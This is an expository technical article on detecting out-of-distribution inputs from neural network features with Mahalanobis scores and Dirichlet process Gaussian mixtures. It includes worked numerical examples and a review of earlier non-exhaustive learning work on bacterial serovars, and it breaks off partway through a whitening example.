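# Dirichlet process Gaussian mixtures for detecting out-of-distribution inputs from deep features

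## Out-of-distribution detection from a network's features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same classes and conditions as the training data. Inputs that do are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. A classifier assigns one of a fixed list of labels to every input, so a network trained on ten kinds of object will also give one of those ten labels to a photograph of an eleventh. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that the system can pass them to a person, switch to a safe state or give no answer. Dirichlet process Gaussian mixtures are a family of statistical models for OOD detection. They describe how the features that a neural network computes for its training data are distributed within each class, and they reserve some probability for a class absent from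 the training data.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that data can differ from the training set. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between input and label changes, typically because a new class appears, as when a classifier of dogs and cats is shown a fox. Most users would want the classifier to still recognise the dog and to flag only the fox. Research on OOD detection in image classification mostly addresses semantic shift.

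### Judging a detector

Almost every detector consists of a function $S(x)$, which returns one number for the input $x$, and a threshold $\lambda$. If a higher score means "more likely in-distribution", the detector accepts $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. A post-hoc detector works on a classifier that has already been trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses a strict definition that rules out both retraining the network and using OOD samples for calibration. Post-hoc detection is useful in practice because, as Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++*, the best classifiers are pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, and few of the people who deploy such a network could repeat the training.

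Accuracy is a poor measure here because, if 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

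For example, a detector might score twenty ID inputs and five OOD inputs. Eighteen of the ID inputs score above 4, and the other two score 2.0 and 1.0. The OOD inputs score 3.1, 2.6, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5. The ID input scores higher in 94 of the 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input, so the AUROC is 94%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, 95% means nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, which puts the threshold at 2.0. Two of the five OOD inputs pass, with scores of 3.1 and 2.6, so the FPR95 is 40%. The same 25 scores give an AUROC of 94%, which sounds excellent, and an FPR95 of 40%, which sounds poor. The AUROC averages over every threshold, whereas FPR95 depends on the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, because they determine how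 low the threshold has to be.

Five OOD inputs are far too few to measure a rate precisely. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed threshold, the standard error of the rate measured on $n$ OOD images is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. This bound is about two percentage points for the 655 images in its dataset and 22 points for five images.

The difficulty of OOD detection depends mostly on the OOD data. Researchers call test images near OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far OOD if they resemble it only slightly. According to *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), post-hoc methods now detect far OOD very well but still do worse on near OOD, because near-OOD images activate class-specific features in much the same way as in-distribution images do. The boundary between near and far is a convention, and the usual two-way split can hide differences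 between methods. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) adds a middle group and finds that a different set of scores does best there.

OpenOOD is the standard test bed. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a single code base for more than thirty methods, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to larger datasets. Each benchmark pairs one ID dataset with a near group and a far group of OOD datasets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near group is CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred other classes) and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group is MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures and Places365 (scenes). When CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset, CIFAR-10 replaces it in the near group and the other OOD datasets stay the same. For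 ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes, the near group is SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group is iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. ImageNet-200 is a smaller version with 200 of the thousand classes and the same OOD datasets.

Zhang and colleagues grouped the CIFAR datasets by content. For ImageNet, they found content too ambiguous a guide among a thousand varied classes, so they grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. This grouping guarantees that near OOD is harder than far OOD on ImageNet. They also treat OOD as the positive class, which can confuse readers comparing papers. Read literally, that would make FPR95 the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues define FPR95 with ID as the positive class,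 as in the example above. AUROC is the same under either convention.

Rozumnyi and colleagues note that several popular OOD datasets, including SSB-hard, Textures and OpenImage-O, contain pictures of ImageNet-1K classes, so a detector is penalized for rightly accepting them. They built their own OOD set from the 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that, on careful inspection, showed none of the thousand classes. Their best pairing of a supervised classifier with a post-hoc detector still accepted 64.4% of these images at the 95% threshold.

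### The classifier's own confidence

The cheapest score is one that the classifier already produces. Its last layer computes one number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of the class probabilities that softmax computes from a network's logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the MSP is 0.94.

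For OOD inputs, this 0.94 can't be read as "94% sure". Hendrycks and Gimpel point to the softmax's exponential, which turns small increases in a logit into large changes in probability. The formula also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 0.94, although every class has a much lower logit than before. An input that resembles none of the classes can therefore get a high probability because it resembles one of them slightly more than the others.

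Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a mean confidence of 91%. MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the digits tended to score even higher. MSP is still used as a baseline because its ranking of inputs is informative even when the scores themselves mean little.

A classifier's confidence is a less reliable signal on harder data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 ImageNet classifiers and found that MSP and three related scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. They attribute this to the scores not separating doubt about which label is right from doubt about whether any label is right. A photograph that shows several known objects gets low confidence even though it is an ordinary ImageNet image. When Li and colleagues used only such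 photographs as the ID set, the AUROC against a set of unfamiliar classes was only around 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident on unfamiliar images. Their confidence on pictures of striped textures was indistinguishable from their confidence on ID images, and a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

### Distance in feature space

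An input's feature vector is the list of $D$ numbers that the network computes one layer before the logits. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman et al., 2025), the central work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs with Dirichlet process mixtures, uses features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network with $D = 512$, and ViT-B-16, a vision transformer with $D = 768$. Training a network to classify images tends to group the feature vectors of each class into a cloud in $D$-dimensional space. A feature-based detector measures how well a new vector fits these clouds. Of the 21 post-hoc detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues compare, ten are feature-based and five use only the logits.

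Fitting a cloud takes more than being close to its centre, because clouds stretch further in some directions than in others. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records their shape. It is a $D \times D$ table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, the covariance of each pair of features, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Together with a mean vector $\mu$ it fixes a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Writing $x$ from here on for the feature vector, the density is

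$$\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu, \Sigma) = (2\pi)^{-D/2}\, |\Sigma|^{-1/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d^2(x)\right), \qquad d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the matrix. The quantity $d^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. It counts distance in units of the cloud's own spread, so that a step along a direction in which the data vary a lot costs little.

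In two dimensions, put the mean at the origin, give both features a variance of 1 and set their covariance to 0.9. The cloud is then a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. Compare the points $A = (2, 2)$ and $B = (1, -1)$. By ordinary Euclidean distance $B$ is closer to the centre, at 1.41 against 2.83. The squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$d^2(A) = \frac{4 + 4 - 2(0.9)(4)}{1 - 0.81} = \frac{0.8}{0.19} \approx 4.2, \qquad d^2(B) = \frac{1 + 1 + 2(0.9)(1)}{0.19} = 20.$$

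The order is now reversed. $A$ lies out along the ellipse, where data are common, while $B$ lies off to the side, where data are rare. The Gaussian density at $A$ is about 2,700 times the density at $B$.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made a detector out of this. The recipe is short. Compute the feature vectors of all $N$ training inputs and average them within each class to get the class means $\hat\mu_k$. Subtract from every vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:

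$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{n:\, y_n = k} (x_n - \hat\mu_k)(x_n - \hat\mu_k)^\top,$$

where $y_n$ is the label of training input $n$. For a new input, take the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean, keep the smallest and put a minus sign in front, so that higher still means more likely in-distribution:

$$S_{\mathrm{MDS}}(x) = -\min_k\, (x - \hat\mu_k)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (x - \hat\mu_k).$$

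This is the Mahalanobis distance score (MDS). A later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance score (RMDS), compares this distance with the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data.

The pooled matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it differs from the covariance of the whole dataset. For example, if one class has values −11 and −9 on a single feature and the other has 9 and 11, the pooled variance is 1, but the variance of all four values is 101, nearly all of it from the gap between the classes. A detector that used the whole-dataset variance would not flag a point at zero as unusual.

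Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians algebraically. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, then the probability of each class given $x$ is a softmax of linear functions of $x$, which is the form of an ordinary classifier's last layer. They took this as a sign that the features of such a classifier "might" be Gaussian. This argument is weak because other distributions lead to the same softmax form, and whether real features are Gaussian has to be measured. But the algebra does show an advantage of distance over confidence. The softmax form appears because the term $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ is the same for every class and cancels from the probabilities. The MDS retains this term, which grows when $x$ moves away from all the classes at once.

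Their published detector also shifted each input slightly in the direction that raised its score, and it combined distances from several layers of the network, with weights learned on validation samples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data, FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 45.5% for the last-layer distance alone and 3.6% with both additions. Müller and Hein report that the field has since moved to using only last-layer features, so "MDS" in recent comparisons usually means the plain formula above, whereas the headline figures of 2018 came from the version with both additions.

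A distance between features cannot detect a difference that the features don't encode. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The Mahalanobis AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because nothing in training had required the network to tell a cat from a dog. For larger networks, they estimated the best achievable performance by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, although a real detector would not have the OOD features. With DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, even this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a near-OOD test. A nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better, so the true limit may be higher. The cat-and-dog result does not depend on this estimate, and the same problem applies to every density model fitted to features, including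 mixtures.

### Gaussian mixtures, with and without labels

A Gaussian mixture joins the clouds into one density:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad \pi_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k = 1.$$

A Gaussian mixture generates a point by picking component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then sampling from that component's Gaussian. If there is one feature and two equally likely components, with means 0 and 6 and each with variance 1, the density is 0.20 at 0 and 0.004 at 3, halfway between the means. A single Gaussian with the mean and variance of the same data has its peak at 3, where there are almost no data.

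A Gaussian mixture can be fitted with or without class labels. With labels, component $k$ is class $k$, so its mean and covariance are simple averages over that class's points, and $\pi_k$ is the class's share of the training data. The MDS uses a mixture of this kind, with one covariance shared by all components. Without labels, the algorithm must infer which component each point belongs to, along with the means and covariances and often the number of components. The components it finds need not match recognisable categories, as one class may split across several components and two similar classes may merge into one.

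Linderman and colleagues use a Dirichlet process mixture with labelled data. Its components are the known training classes, and the only open question is whether a new input belongs to some further class. Textbooks mostly present mixtures as tools for unlabelled data, especially Dirichlet process mixtures, because these leave the number of clusters open. Müller and Hein wrote in 2025 that Gaussian mixtures had worked in small-scale settings with changes to the network's training, but that attempts to use them as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale had so far failed. The MDS amounts to a labelled Gaussian mixture with a shared covariance and does run at that scale, so the problem must lie with more flexible mixtures.

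A finite mixture also shares a fault with the softmax. Given a feature vector $x$, Bayes' rule assigns component $k$ the probability $\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, \Sigma_k) / p(x)$, and these $K$ probabilities sum to one even when $x$ is far from every component. The density $p(x)$ does fall with distance, but using it to detect out-of-distribution inputs requires choosing a threshold. A Dirichlet process prior adds a term to the sum for a class with no training data, so the model can assign a probability to $x$ belonging to none of the existing classes.

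## How a Dirichlet process mixture gives the probability of an unseen class

A Bayesian version of the finite mixture starts with a prior on the weights $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. The usual choice is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of $K$ non-negative numbers that sum to one, with the same parameter $\alpha/K$ for every component. Suppose $N$ points already have component labels, $N_k$ of them in component $k$. After averaging over the unknown weights, the probability that the next point comes from component $k$ is

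$$\frac{N_k + \alpha/K}{N + \alpha}.$$

Every component therefore starts with a fraction $\alpha/K$ of an imaginary point. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and two components have 50 real points each. If $K = 10$, the eight empty components have 0.1 imaginary points each, or 0.8 together. If $K = 1{,}000$, the 998 empty components have only 0.001 each, but 0.998 together. As $K$ grows, the total for the empty components approaches $\alpha$. Teh's lecture slides *Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2012) derive the Dirichlet process mixture from this limit. The mixture has no fixed number of components, but the probability that the next point belongs to none of the components seen so far is still a definite number.

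### The seating rule

In the limit, the next point joins class $k$ or starts a new class with probabilities

$$P(\text{class } k) = \frac{N_k}{N + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new class}) = \frac{\alpha}{N + \alpha}.$$

Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process. The name comes from imagining customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or takes an empty table with probability proportional to the concentration $\alpha$.

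With $\alpha = 1$, the second customer joins the first with probability 1/2, and the third then joins them with probability 2/3, so all three share a table with probability 1/3. The probability that the first two sit together and the third sits alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The probability that the first and third sit together and the second sits alone is also 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. In general, the probability of an arrangement depends on the table sizes, not on the order of arrival. A prior for training data needs this property because the order of a training set is arbitrary.

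The rule favours large tables. If 100 customers occupy exactly two tables, a split of 99 and 1 is about fifty times as probable as a split of 50 and 50, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class, are very different from a typical draw from this prior.

*Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems* (Antoniak, 1974) derives how quickly new values appear. The $n$-th observation is new with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + n - 1)$, regardless of which earlier observations share values. New values become rarer as $n$ grows, but their expected total keeps growing, roughly as $\alpha \log(1 + n/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a hundred observations contain about five different values on average.

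### The process behind the rule

The seating rule follows from a more general object. Ferguson (1973), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Some Nonparametric Problems*, wanted a prior over entire probability distributions that was broad enough to come close to almost any distribution and still simple enough to update with data. His Dirichlet process has two ingredients, a base distribution $H$ and the concentration $\alpha$. A draw from the process is itself a probability distribution $G$. For every way of cutting the space into finitely many pieces $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the probabilities that $G$ gives to the pieces follow a Dirichlet distribution:

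$$\big(G(B_1), \dots, G(B_m)\big) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}\big(\alpha H(B_1), \dots, \alpha H(B_m)\big).$$

Ferguson proved that after $n$ observations from $G$, the posterior is again a Dirichlet process, with concentration $\alpha + n$. Its mean weights the base distribution by $\alpha$ and the observed data by $n$, which is why Antoniak describes $\alpha$ as a kind of "prior sample size".

A draw $G$ is always discrete, meaning that it puts all its probability on a list of separate values, even if $H$ is smooth. Ferguson counted this as a disadvantage, because a sample from $G$ will eventually contain two observations that are exactly equal. Two different photographs practically never produce identical feature vectors, so the process is a poor direct model of features. A mixture avoids the problem by using the process to model the parameters of the classes instead of the features themselves.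 Each input first gets a parameter $\theta$, such as a mean and a covariance, and then a feature vector from the Gaussian with that parameter. Two inputs with the same $\theta$ belong to the same class but have different features. Antoniak analysed samples distorted by random error in this way, and Linderman and colleagues credit the mixture model for clustering and density estimation to a 1984 paper by Albert Lo.

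Ferguson's definition does not give a direct recipe for generating $G$. Sethuraman (1994), in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors*, supplied a simple one, known as stick-breaking. Start with a stick of length 1, break off a random fraction $v_1$, then break off a fraction $v_2$ of what remains, and continue without end. The lengths of the pieces are the class weights:

$$v_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1, \alpha), \qquad \pi_k = v_k \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1 - v_i), \qquad \theta_k \sim H.$$

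Each break removes an average fraction $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the remaining stick. With $\alpha = 1$, the pieces have expected lengths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the expected remainder after ten breaks is about 0.001. With $\alpha = 10$, it is still 0.39. Some of the stick is always left over, so an unseen class always has nonzero probability.

If customers choose tables with the probabilities $\pi_k$, averaging over all possible sticks gives the seating rule. The standard proof relied on abstract properties of the Dirichlet process. *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process* (Miller, 2018) gives a direct proof without measure theory. Some algorithms for unlabelled data use the stick itself and cut it off after a finite number of pieces.

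### The rule for a new input

The seating rule gives the probability of a new class before the detector has seen the input. Its features $x$ then change that probability through Bayes' rule, which needs the density of $x$ under each class. Since nobody knows a class's true parameters, the model averages over them. For a class with training data $\mathcal{D}_k$, the average runs over the parameters that remain plausible given those data. The result is the posterior predictive density

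$$p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_k)\, d\theta.$$

A new class has no data, so the average runs over the prior instead and gives the prior predictive density $p_0(x) = \int p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$. Multiplying each density by its seating weight gives the central rule for these detectors:

$$P(y = k \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \propto N_k\, p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k), \qquad P(y = \text{new} \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \propto \alpha\, p_0(x).$$

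The prior predictive density assumes that OOD inputs come from a new class drawn from the same distribution as the known classes. This is reasonable for a new species in a collection of animal photographs, but much less so for random noise or images from a broken camera.

The probability that $x$ is ID is the sum of the terms for the known classes divided by the sum of all the terms. Dividing top and bottom by $N p_0(x)$ gives

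$$P(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{\sum_k N_k\, p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)}{\alpha\, p_0(x) + \sum_k N_k\, p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)} = \frac{e^{S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x)}}{\alpha/N + e^{S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x)}} = \sigma\!\left(S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x) - \log\frac{\alpha}{N}\right),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the logistic function and

$$S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\, \frac{p(x \mid \mathcal{D}_k)}{p_0(x)}$$

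is the DPMM score, short for Dirichlet process mixture model. It is high when the known classes explain $x$ much better than a hypothetical new class would. The log-odds of being ID are the score minus the threshold $\log(\alpha/N)$, and the outlier probability is one minus the ID probability.

Linderman and colleagues prove this result, but their printed statement mixes two normalisations. It weights the classes by $N_k/N$, as above, but gives the threshold as $\log(\alpha/\overline{N})$, where $\overline{N} = N/K$ is the average class size. The weights and the threshold must both use $N$ or both use $\overline{N}$. Mixing them raises the threshold by $\log K$, which multiplies the odds of an outlier by the number of classes, a factor of 1,000 for ImageNet-1K. This error changes any probability computed from the printed formula, but it doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so it doesn't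 affect the AUROC.

### A worked example in one dimension

A simple example has one feature and two classes with 50 training points each. The training points average −2 in one class and 2 in the other, and the variance within each class is 1. The class means have a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 4, and $\alpha = 1$.

For the class on the right, the prior has a precision (inverse variance) of 1/4 and the data add 50. The posterior for the class mean therefore has variance 1/50.25 ≈ 0.02 and is centred at 100/50.25 ≈ 1.99, slightly closer to zero than the average of the data. Adding the within-class variance of 1 gives a posterior predictive density of $\mathcal{N}(1.99,\, 1.02)$. By symmetry, the density for the class on the left is $\mathcal{N}(-1.99,\, 1.02)$. The prior predictive density is $\mathcal{N}(0, 5)$, where 5 is the sum of the prior variance, 4, and the within-class variance,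 1.

At $x = 6$ the right-hand class has density 0.000149 and the left-hand class contributes almost nothing. The prior predictive density is 0.00487. The outlier probability is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.00487}{1 \times 0.00487 + 50 \times 0.000149} \approx 0.40.$$

The same calculation at four points, with three values of $\alpha$, gives the following outlier probabilities.

| $x$ | DPMM score | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
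|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.15 | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.057 |
| 6 | −4.18 | 0.061 | 0.396 | 0.867 |
| 8 | −11.21 | 0.987 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The point at 6 lies four standard deviations from the nearest class, and its density is about 33 times higher under a new class than under that one. Its outlier probability is still below one half, because the nearest class has a prior weight of 50 and a new class has a prior weight of 1. Making $\alpha$ ten times larger multiplies the odds of an outlier by ten at every $x$. On the right, the outlier probability reaches one half at $x = 6.89$, $6.15$ and $5.23$ for $\alpha = 0.1$, $1$ and $10$. The order of the four points stays the same, since the score does not contain $\alpha$.

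The model would classify most inputs from an unseen class centred midway between the known classes as ID. At $x = 0$, the prior predictive density is about three times the density of either class, yet with $\alpha = 1$ the model gives the point a 97% probability of being ID. Far from the data, the outlier probability is close to 1. At $x = 30$, the prior predictive density is about $10^{-40}$, so the point would be extremely unlikely under a new class too. But the density of the known classes is even smaller because their Gaussians are narrower, and the rule depends only on the ratio. The model is right to treat the point as an outlier, but the result depends on how two Gaussian tails compare in a region with no data.

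### Earlier detectors of outliers and missing classes

Statisticians first used Dirichlet process mixtures to find outliers within a dataset, without labels. Shotwell and Slate (2011), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection with Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, look for the most probable division of the data into clusters and treat the members of very small clusters as outliers. Their criterion uses $\alpha$ and a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Savitsky (2016), in *Scalable Approximate Bayesian Inference for Outlier Detection under Informative Sampling*, also flags small clusters, to find erroneous submissions to government surveys of businesses before the results are due.

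Although a small cluster is a sensible sign of an error in a survey, it is a poor sign of a new class, because a new class may well have many samples. This problem arose in research on bacteria. Salmonella alone has more than 2,400 known serovars (varieties within a species), and mutation produces new ones, so no training library can be complete. In an outbreak, many samples of an unknown serovar may turn up within a short time. Learning from a training set that lacks some of the classes is called non-exhaustive learning.

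Akova, Dundar and Davisson (2010), in *A Machine-Learning Approach to Detecting Unknown Bacterial Serovars*, detected new classes and added them to the training set as they appeared. Dundar, Akova and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Nonexhaustive Learning for Online Discovery and Modeling of Emerging Classes*, criticised that method because it created new classes from the likelihoods alone, and introduced a Dirichlet process prior. They gave the rule above for labelled classes, with Gaussian features and a prior estimated from the known classes. Linderman and colleagues do not cite this work, although their rule for a new class is the same. They add the connection to the Mahalanobis scores used on deep features, and priors suited to hundreds of dimensions.

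To decide whether an input belongs to a new class, Dundar and colleagues compare the new-class term with the largest known-class term, whereas the other paper's outlier probability compares it with the sum of the known-class terms. In the one-dimensional example with $\alpha = 20$, the new-class term at $x = 0$ is 3.6 and each of the two known classes has a term of 2.8. A new class is the most probable single label, but the outlier probability is only 0.39 because the known-class terms add up to 5.6. The sum is better for OOD detection because it does not matter which known class an input belongs to.

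Dundar and colleagues tested their method on 2,054 samples from 28 serovars. Each sample was an image of the light scattered when a laser hit a bacterial colony, reduced to 50 features. They removed four serovars from the training set and then presented the test samples one at a time. Because the true labels of earlier test samples were unknown, the algorithm kept up to 2,000 alternative histories of class assignments, extended each one when a sample arrived, and discarded the improbable ones. The method correctly classified 91.1% of samples from the known serovars, compared with 91.2% for the 2010 method and 94.0% for a classifier trained on all 28.

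| Accuracy on the four missing serovars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on all 28 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Akova and colleagues | 60.5% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 92.5% |
| Dundar and colleagues | 75.7% | 90.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The new method was better on every missing serovar and came close to the full classifier on three of them. It also split each missing serovar into fewer clusters, an average of 1.2 to 2.0 compared with 1.7 to 5.5 for the other method, which matters because a laboratory has to analyse each unknown cluster. The two methods shared a Gaussian model but differed in the prior and the inference algorithm, so the gain can't be attributed to the Dirichlet process alone. The comparison also used only one dataset and one choice of missing classes.

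*Bayesian Non-Exhaustive Classification A Case Study* (2016) later applied the rule to records that share a personal name, where each new record belongs either to a known person or to someone not yet in the data.

### What the Dirichlet process contributes when the labels are known

For a detector with labelled training data, the Dirichlet process supplies only two things: the term for a new class and the weights $N_k$. A much simpler model gives the same formula. Set aside a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ for a new class, divide the rest among the known classes in proportion to their size, and use the same predictive densities. Bayes' rule then gives

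$$P(\text{ID} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(S_{\mathrm{DPMM}}(x) - \log\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}\right).$$

The two models agree exactly when $\varepsilon = \alpha/(N + \alpha)$. In the worked example this is 1/101.

Since $\alpha$ only moves the threshold, it cannot change the AUROC. Linderman and colleagues compute their benchmark results from the score alone, so changing $\alpha$ would not alter them. The class-size weights also matter little. If all classes have the same size, as in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each weight is $1/K$ and shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on the predictive densities, which come from ordinary Bayesian statistics for Gaussian classes.

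The choice of $\alpha$ does affect the probability of a new class, but the seating rule is an awkward way to set that probability. Collecting twice as many images of the same classes halves the prior odds of a new class, although the extra images may provide no information about how often new classes appear in use. Antoniak showed that the number of distinct values in a sample contains all the sample's information about $\alpha$, which suggests setting $\alpha$ from the number of training classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training images, and $\alpha$ would have to be about 106 for the expected number of classes among them to be 1,000. The prior probability of a new class would then be roughly one in 12,000. This figure is not meaningful, because the images did not arrive as a random stream. The makers of the dataset chose both the classes and the number of images in each.

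Dundar and colleagues saw this problem. They counted every known class as a single point, regardless of its size, and chose $\alpha$ from their stated belief that 95% of new samples would come from known classes. They simulated seating sequences and arrived at $\alpha = 10$. It is unclear how this value fits with counting each class once, since with 24 known classes it gives a new class a prior probability of 10/34, or 29%, on the next sample, rather than 5%. They also pointed out that the probability of a new class tends to zero as data accumulate, and suggested the Pitman–Yor process, a generalisation that gives more control over how quickly new classes become rare.

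With the Dirichlet process, each known class is still modeled as a single Gaussian, even if its photographs form two separate groups in feature space. Dundar and colleagues noted this limitation and proposed using a mixture within each class. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Non-exhaustive Learning* (2019) developed such a two-layer model.

The probabilistic reading is still useful because it gives a reason for dividing by $p_0(x)$, which the plain Mahalanobis score does not do and the relative one does approximately. It also accounts for the greater uncertainty about small classes. Suppose two classes both average 2 in the worked example, one with two training points and the other with fifty. At $x = 5$ the posterior predictive density is 0.0091 for the smaller class and 0.0047 for the larger one, because the mean of the smaller class is less certain. A score that treats the class average as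 the true mean would not distinguish between the two. This uncertainty is much greater with hundreds of features and few images per class, especially for covariances.

As flagged inputs accumulate, the Dirichlet process can group them into new classes, whereas a fixed threshold only flags each one separately. Suppose the detector in the example assigns $x = 8$ to a new class and the next input is 8.2. The new class has one point and a posterior predictive density of $\mathcal{N}(6.4,\, 1.8)$. The second input joins it with probability 0.998, and the model starts to learn a class that nobody labelled.

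For a single input in a deep network's feature space, the outlier probability can be less reliable than the one-dimensional example suggests, because the log density ratio adds up contributions from every feature. An error of only 0.05 per feature, always in the same direction, adds up to about 38 over 768 features, which multiplies the odds by more than $10^{16}$. No sensible choice of $\alpha$ could offset that. The score may still rank inputs well, but it can be read as a probability only if the features are close to Gaussian within each class.

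## Preparing the features and testing the Gaussian assumption

Linderman and colleagues transform the feature vectors before they fit a mixture, because raw features are often strongly correlated and some hardly vary. Their transformation is linear, so it can remove correlations, but it cannot make a class with a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution Gaussian. Müller and Hein tested how close real classes are to Gaussian on a range of networks. For most of these networks, scaling every feature vector to the same length, a nonlinear step, brings the features closer to what the model assumes.

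### Whitening and rotation

The linear transformation has four steps.

1. Subtract the mean of all training features, so that the data are centred on the origin.
2. Compute the total covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$ and decompose it as $U \Lambda U^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), and $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each one (its eigenvalue). Drop the directions with a variance below about $10^{-7}$.
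3. Whiten the features by dividing by the standard deviation along each remaining direction: $x' = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top x$. The total covariance is now the identity matrix.
4. Compute the average within-class covariance of the whitened features, decompose it as $V S V^\top$, and rotate the features into its eigenvectors: $z = V^\top x'$.

Dropping directions with almost no variance avoids dividing by a number close to zero. For example, if one feature always equals the sum of two others, the variance along one direction is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

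A small example has two features and two equally common classes, with means $(2, 4)$ and $(-2, -4)$ and the same covariance within each class. The data are already centred and no direction is close to constant, so only the last two steps change anything. The total and within-class covariances of the raw features are

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 21 & 12 \\ 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

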